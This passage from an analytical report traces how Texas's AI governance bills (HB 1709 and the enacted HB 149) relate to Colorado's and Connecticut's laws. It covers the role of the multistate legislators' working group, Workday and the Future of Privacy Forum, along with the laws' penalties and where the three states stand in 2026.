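The working group's part in this is less clear. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group on March 1, 2024, but that can't explain the matching text, because legislators had introduced all six bills by February 15. Members might have shared the text earlier, since they had been meeting for months under rules that kept their conversations private. Workday said that it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. If so, its wording must have reached those states indirectly, and a network in which legislators share drafts is one plausible route.

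Texas's absence from The Record's list is weak evidence about Capriglione, because the Texas legislature did not meet in regular session in 2024. A later study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), compared three model bills with 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, a period in which he filed both versions of TRAIGA. The study was a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had criticised the Workday model and had no obvious reason to understate that model's reach.

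Their program split each text into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and scored how closely the rest matched by counting the insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into another. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more. Three bills from 2023, five from 2024 and one from early 2025 were highly similar to Workday's model, and none of them came from Texas.

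One Texas bill did match a different model bill, from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes legislation for state legislators. The study's state totals don't identify that Texas bill, so it may not have been Capriglione's.

Maroney's bill, Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, also fell below the threshold, which seems to contradict The Record. The findings probably differ because Pham and colleagues used only the latest version of each bill, while The Record examined an early draft that Maroney was still revising. Their method could also miss a company's influence because they cut bills longer than 5,000 words down to the passages around their search terms, and because a legislator can adopt a company's idea without copying its sentences. The study is good evidence that Capriglione did not copy Workday's bill wholesale, but it can't rule out that the company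 influenced him.

In his defence, Maroney said the industry was spending heavily to defeat the bills. He pointed to the Consumer Technology Association's advertisements and website, and said that academics and civil society had also helped with the drafting, Bedayn and colleagues reported. The lobbying shows that the industry as a whole had not got what it wanted, but some companies may have, because they wanted different things. Workday sells hiring software across the country and wanted states to settle on one model, preferably its own. It endorsed California's bill after legislators removed a provision that would have let individuals sue.

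### Did FPF steer the states towards European rules?

Free-market groups had nearly the opposite complaint, that the bills would burden developers and that FPF was behind them. On January 24, 2025, three days before the feedback sessions, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, challenged FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about FPF's role in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky replied that FPF was a "neutral facilitator", according to a press article excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*.

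A month later, on February 25, Polonetsky published a fuller answer. He wrote that FPF did not try to import European-style regulation and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that it would not work in the United States. He also wrote that FPF "did not play any role" in Capriglione's Texas bill and had taken no position on it. According to Polonetsky, Capriglione had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank once led by Brooke Rollins, President Trump's agriculture secretary. Polonetsky also announced that FPF would stop supporting the working group because misperceptions about the group could damage FPF's reputation for being nonpartisan.

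Cruz did not accept this. In April he called FPF "a key player in the creation" of the Texas bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. But his letter to FPF offers very little evidence for that. A footnote lists House Bill 1709 among state measures "developed with FPF's assistance" but cites no source for that assistance. Cruz had better evidence on Connecticut, where FPF had submitted written comments on Maroney's bill in February 2024.

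FPF did host a discussion of House Bill 1709. Its senior vice president, John Verdi, was due to give opening remarks at both feedback sessions, and its staff helped find speakers for the group's other meetings. A host can influence legislators through its choice of experts, even if it never suggests a clause. But Capriglione had already filed the bill before the feedback sessions, and by then he had been collecting comments from Texas companies and other groups for a year. Polonetsky's denial is believable as a statement about drafting, but too sweeping if "any role" includes organising a public hearing on the text.

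His account of the Texas Public Policy Foundation's part is harder to assess, because FPF was under attack from conservatives and had an obvious reason to emphasise a conservative partner. Polonetsky did mention a recent event at the foundation where Capriglione described the local hearings and consultations behind the bill. That description supports the claim that the bill was a Texas product, but it doesn't show who wrote which section.

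House Bill 1709 could have resembled European law without a think tank's involvement, since legislators can read the European Union's AI Act themselves. The accusations about Europe and Workday could also both be true, because a bill could require European-style risk assessments and still contain an industry-friendly exemption from them. According to the article excerpted by R Street Institute, free-market critics disliked the required assessments, and consumer groups disliked a waiver for systems with enough human review.

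### Why FPF left

FPF cited its reputation as the reason for withdrawing, which fits the timing, since it withdrew a month after Thierer's challenge. Cruz asked whether FPF had left because of President Trump's January order that agencies end "equity-related" grants. FPF held grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

Polonetsky had already written that those grants did not pay for the working group and that over 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector. This answers the charge that taxpayers had funded the group, but an organisation with federal grants still has reason to avoid a fight with the administration, whatever the grants pay for. Cruz also pointed out that FPF had retitled a 2024 press release about the grants so that it no longer mentioned President Biden's executive order on AI. That suggests FPF was worried about how the new administration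 saw it. There is no direct evidence that FPF left because of the grants.

### After FPF

The group continued without its convener. In May 2025 Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland Democrat on the steering committee, was preparing a letter against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. She was seeking support from Republicans who had signed the December letter, including Capriglione, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025).

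When the Senate dropped the moratorium on July 1, Capriglione, Hester and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, told Privacy Daily that the group would meet the following day to discuss next steps. Priestley said members would talk about the group's formal structure, and that the moratorium had brought legislators from the two parties closer together. The working group does not appear to have announced another convener under its old name.

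Instead, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy launched a State AI Policy Forum for legislators and their staff, which first met on September 26, 2025. The centre's announcement, *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025), describes a neutral venue under the Chatham House Rule, with a steering committee of legislators and a council of academic advisers. Attendance is by invitation, whereas any state official could join FPF's group. The stated focus is on "knowledge building rather than outcomes", so the forum may be less likely to be accused of promoting particular bills.

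Journalists disagreed about whether Princeton's forum was the same group. MLex (2025) called the forum a continuation of the one organised in 2023 and said lawmakers would use it to prepare for 2026. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called it a new group that offered legislators a fresh start. Kshirsagar does not mention the earlier group. Princeton's forum does much of the same work, but the announcement doesn't establish that Princeton took over the old group or its members.

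Some of the more practical coordination had moved elsewhere by March 2026. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private Signal chat with nine state lawmakers from seven states. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had signed the 2024 letter, started it in 2025. Its members share bill language and compare what lobbyists tell each of them. While working on New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, Bores and his co-sponsor dropped a weakened section on outside audits, partly because others in the chat feared it would become the most any state could demand.

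That is closer to joint drafting than anything the working group did in public, and a small group of like-minded legislators can do it more easily than a bipartisan group of 200. But the chat has no Republicans, so its members can't use it to test a draft on legislators from both parties before anyone files it, as Capriglione's presence helped the working group do.

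## How closely did the Texas AI bills follow those of Colorado and Connecticut?

House Bill 1709, which Capriglione filed in December 2024, followed Colorado's 2024 law closely and in places used the same sentences. House Bill 149, which replaced it in March 2025 and became law that June, dropped most of what the earlier bill shared with Colorado's law.

### The framework in Connecticut and Colorado

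Maroney's 2024 Connecticut bill and the Colorado law Rodriguez sponsored that year both aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defines this as unlawful treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of traits such as age, race or disability. Because the definition includes "impact", it covers unintended discrimination.

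Colorado required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of such discrimination. A company that took sensible precautions would therefore not break the law just because its software was biased. If the company had also carried out the law's more specific duties, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The bill before the Connecticut General Assembly (2024) contained the same duty and presumption for developers.

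Colorado would have required a large landlord that used software to screen tenants to have a risk management policy and an impact assessment, a written analysis of the software's purpose, data, outputs, limitations and risk of discrimination. The landlord would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, using documents from the developer. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software before deciding on their applications. Rejected applicants could have gotten the main reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review if technically feasible. A landlord that discovered the software had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Landlords with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped the policy and assessment on certain conditions, but they would still have owed applicants the notices.

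All these duties depended on whether the software was a "substantial factor" in the decision. *U.S. State AI Legislation*, a Future of Privacy Forum report (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), traces that term from Maroney's bill to the Colorado law. The term was a compromise between covering any software that "facilitates" a decision and only software that is the "controlling factor". Colorado's version covered AI output that helps make a decision and could change the result.

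Industry found the compromise unclear, and civil rights groups thought it offered too little protection. Rice and colleagues cite an investigation of 391 employers under a New York City law on hiring software, which found only 18 published audits and 13 notices. The figures don't distinguish employers who broke the law from those who decided it didn't cover them, a problem that arises when companies judge for themselves how much their software influences decisions.

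Connecticut did not pass the framework it had helped to create. The state Senate approved Maroney's bill in April 2024 with 24 votes in favour, according to LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but the bill went no further. His 2025 version required "integrators", as well as developers and deployers, to use reasonable care, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Senate passed that bill too, but the House adjourned without voting on it, according to an update to BABL AI's *Connecticut Proposes Groundbreaking AI Regulation* (2024).

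### What House Bill 1709 copied and what it changed

Capriglione sent interested parties a 41-page draft before he filed the bill. Government Technology reported that the draft drew on written comments he had gathered earlier. The commenters preferred to cover only high-risk uses, which may explain the framework, but much of the wording came from other sources.

House Bill 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, states the developer's duty of reasonable care in the same words as the Colorado law. The bill requires an impact assessment with eight parts. Seven match Colorado's almost exactly, and the eighth covers cybersecurity. The bill also repeats most of Colorado's list of technologies that do not normally count as high-risk, including calculators and spell-checkers.

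Capriglione's additions made the bill broader in some ways. Colorado listed eight areas of consequential decisions, and House Bill 1709 added five more: criminal justice, utilities, transport, elections and "constitutionally protected services or products". It also banned six uses of AI, including social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. Several of these bans covered uses with a harmful effect as well as those with a harmful purpose.

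Other changes made House Bill 1709 narrower. It exempted small businesses entirely, as the TDPSA largely does, and counted software as a substantial factor only if a decision-maker weighed it "more heavily than any other factor". If a landlord had given the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 45%, the Texas bill would not have covered the software, but Colorado's law would have, because the score could change the result.

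The bill's protection of job applicants was also doubtful. Its list of consequential decisions included employment, but its duty of reasonable care protected "consumers", defined to exclude anyone acting in an employment context. Colorado defined a consumer as any resident of the state.

### The rewrite of March 2025

House Bill 149 kept the title *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* but dropped the category of high-risk systems, the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. It banned a few intentional harms instead of requiring precautions from everyone who builds or uses such systems. The enacted rules are in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code.

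| | Colorado law as passed in 2024 | House Bill 1709 as filed | House Bill 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | High-risk systems in eight areas | High-risk systems in thirteen areas, plus six banned uses; small businesses exempt | Any AI system, but only for listed harmful uses |
| **Trigger for liability** | Lack of reasonable care or breach of a specific duty | The same, plus any banned use | Intent, for the main bans on private firms |
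| **Duties on private firms** | Risk policy, impact assessment, notice, explanation, appeal | Much the same | Obey the bans; health care providers must disclose AI |
| **Duties on government** | None separate from those on deployers | New council to advise and train agencies | Disclose AI to people who interact with it; no social scoring; limits on biometric identification |
| **Enforcement** | Attorney general | Attorney general; licensing agencies for banned uses | Attorney general; licensing agencies only on the attorney general's recommendation |
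| **Cure period** | None, but a defence for firms that find and fix violations | 30 days | 60 days |

House Bill 149 prohibits developing or deploying AI with the aim of inciting suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. It also prohibits building a system for the sole purpose of violating constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. A private landlord in Texas therefore doesn't have to assess its tenant-screening software, tell applicants about it or hear their appeals. If the software rejects far more applicants of one race, the attorney general still needs other evidence of intent, such as an email asking the developer for that result, because the act states that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent.

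The March version was slightly broader than the final law. It still let people appeal AI decisions that harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, and get an explanation. It also barred online platforms from using AI to restrict users' political speech. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), as a Senate committee approved it on May 21, omitted both provisions. The full Senate passed the bill two days later, and the House accepted the Senate's changes on May 30, according to Plural's *HB 149* (2025).

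Parts of the old framework remain in the enforcement provisions. If someone complains through the attorney general's website, the attorney general can ask a company about its system's purpose, data, outputs, performance, limitations and monitoring. This covers most of what was in the old impact assessment. The main omission is the analysis of whether the system might discriminate, and the company has to provide the other information only when asked.

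The enacted text also presumes that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care. A more important change affects the defence for companies that catch their own violations. Under Colorado's law and the March version of House Bill 149, a company had to discover and cure the violation to use this defence. The enacted Texas text mentions only discovering it, for example through testing or outside feedback. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation and did nothing, though a court might hesitate to read it that way.

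### Why Capriglione rewrote the bill

Capriglione told IAPP that Colorado focused on high-risk uses and Texas on harmful misuse. That describes the Texas law's bans fairly, but it overstates what the law can do about harm in general, because an unintended harm usually doesn't violate it. He also indicated that much of the law was meant to stop businesses from *knowingly* deploying harmful systems, but knowledge isn't enough to violate the discrimination clause, which requires intent. If a landlord learned that its software was biased and kept using it, the attorney general would still have to persuade a court that the landlord intended the harm.

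He gave a practical reason for putting more duties on government. Restricting agencies "is actually easier to get done because it's a public process", he said. That may be true, but it doesn't make agencies the main source of the problem, since private companies make most decisions about jobs, loans and rental homes.

Before the rewrite, opponents of House Bill 1709 such as Hodan Omaar and Dean Ball had criticized Capriglione. Technology companies and their trade groups had also supplied speakers for the working group's January feedback sessions. Capriglione later told IAPP that "we didn't want to be overburdensome" and that he and his colleagues had listened to industry. His comments indicate that business concerns influenced the law. He did not say which objection led him to drop the high-risk framework, or whether he thought the framework was wrong or merely impossible to pass.

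Robert Brown, the Latham & Watkins lawyer, suggested to IAPP that the legislation may also have been scaled back to placate members of Congress who wanted a complete moratorium on state AI laws. The timing makes his inference less likely to explain the main change. Capriglione introduced House Bill 149 in March, and the moratorium appeared in the federal budget bill in May, by which time, Capriglione told IAPP, most of the work was finished. Brown's theory fits the later cuts better, although legislators could have seen the hostility in Washington before anyone proposed a moratorium.

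By June, Governor Greg Abbott was openly concerned about federal action. In a signing statement attached to the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he wrote that if federal law prohibited state enforcement, agencies should make sure Texas did not lose federal funding. The statement is evidence of Abbott's priorities but not of Capriglione's reasons in March.

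The rewrite met many of the free-market objections and gave consumer groups less than the original bill had. House Bill 149 bars private lawsuits, which the Consumer Federation of America had wanted, and has special provisions for insurers and banks. The text also supports Brown's expectation that the bill would have a limited effect on private companies, since a company that does not intend to cause harm has little to change.

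### Could an insurer owe $1 billion?

The penalties look severe in Capriglione's example of an insurer that wrongly denies policies to 5,000 homeowners. He compared the liability for each denial to Illinois' biometric privacy law, under which companies could once owe money for every scan of a fingerprint or face. At the $80,000 to $200,000 per violation that IAPP quoted, 5,000 denials would cost the insurer $400 million to $1 billion.

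The enacted text doesn't support that total, because the higher range applies only to violations that a court finds "uncurable". The penalty for a curable violation that the company fails to cure is $10,000 to $12,000, which would make the total $50 million to $60 million. Reopening the applications might cure most of the denials, but it would not help a homeowner whose house had burned down in the meantime, so a court might put some of the denials in the higher range.

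The insurer would also have 60 days to fix the problem after the attorney general notified it. If it did so, documented the fix and changed its policies where necessary, the attorney general could not sue, and Capriglione acknowledged that the insurer would owe nothing.

It is also unclear whether each denial would count as a separate violation. The act bans developing or deploying a system with a forbidden intent, so a court could treat one deployment as one violation however many people it affected, though the act adds $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

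The bans also have two more basic problems. First, none of them covers an honest mistake. A tool that turns down homeowners because it misreads roof photographs does not discriminate against a protected class, and the discrimination ban does not cover accidental discrimination because it requires intent. Second, the discrimination ban does not apply to insurance services if the insurer is subject to the state's insurance laws on unfair discrimination or unfair practices. This exemption also covers developers of AI systems that insurers use. It was not in the March version of the discrimination clause, but it was in the Senate committee's version by May 21.

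The insurer in Capriglione's example would therefore probably owe nothing under House Bill 149, even if it never fixed the tool, though it could still face action under insurance law. Colorado's 2024 law also treated insurers as compliant, but only if they were subject to the state's separate rules on insurers' use of algorithms and consumer data, while Texas requires only that they be subject to general insurance law.

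### The three beliefs in the open letter

Capriglione filed House Bill 1709 eleven days after the working group published its open letter. The bill was broadly consistent with the letter's three beliefs, but the law he passed six months later was much less consistent with them.

The first belief, that AI policy should start from strong privacy laws, fits Texas best because the TDPSA was already in force. House Bill 149 has a mixed effect on privacy. The Senate committee's version clarified that people do not consent to biometric collection merely because someone else posted their photograph online. But it also exempted the training of AI systems from the state's biometric consent law, unless someone uses the system to identify a particular person.

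The second was that people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them. House Bill 1709 would have required companies to tell people when this was happening and to list the factors involved. Under House Bill 149, a state agency must tell people when they are interacting with AI, and a health care provider must tell patients when it uses AI in their care. The bill therefore requires an agency to disclose a chatbot that gives out office hours, but doesn't require a bank to disclose its loan software.

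The final law contains even less on human oversight, the third belief. Its AI chapter doesn't require a human to review any decision, and the right of appeal was removed before the Senate vote. The attorney general can ask a company about its oversight process after a complaint, but the chapter doesn't require the company to have such a process.

### The three states in 2026

House Bill 149 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its enforcement alone may be a poor way to judge it, because the attorney general has other options, such as the consumer protection laws that Ken Paxton used against OpenAI. House Bill 149 would have made Paxton wait 60 days before suing and, for most claims, prove intent.

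Colorado's original law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in 2024, and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in federal court, and the state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 189. Rodriguez was one of its sponsors, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

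Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, as House Bill 149 did, and adds a 60-day cure period. The cure period expires in 2030, and the attorney general can refuse it to knowing or repeat violators. But the law keeps the rights that Texas gave up. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that companies must tell people when software will materially influence a consequential decision. If the result is unfavourable, they must explain the decision within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though in May xAI was planning to ask the court to block it.

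Maroney finally got an AI bill through both chambers in Connecticut in spring 2026, 32–4 in the Senate and 131–17 in the House, according to *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Governor Ned Lamont, who had threatened to veto earlier AI bills, announced on June 2 that he had signed it. Maroney said in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Connecticut Governor's Office, 2026) that the law shields residents "from potential bias in the hiring process".

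The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) regulates employers' use of decision software mainly through disclosure. Employers that deploy such software from October 2027 must tell applicants and employees in writing what it is for, which personal data it uses and where the data come from. The employment provisions do not impose a duty of reasonable care or require impact assessments. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that the law also avoids the term "algorithmic discrimination", which had drawn a legal challenge in Colorado. However, an employer accused of discrimination can't use the software as a defence, and a court may consider whether the employer tested it for bias, which gives employers a reason to test even though the law doesn't require it.

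In other areas the Connecticut act goes well beyond Maroney's original framework. It restricts companion chatbots for minors and protects employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It also directs state officials to study a "sandbox", a programme that lets companies test AI products under lighter rules, and to ask states that already have one about a shared scheme. Those states include Texas, which created its sandbox through House Bill 149.

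The three laws will give a rejected job applicant very different rights once all of them apply in late 2027. An employer in Connecticut will have to disclose the software before making its decision. An employer in Colorado will also have to explain the rejection, and the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider it. A private employer in Texas will not have to tell the applicant that it used AI.
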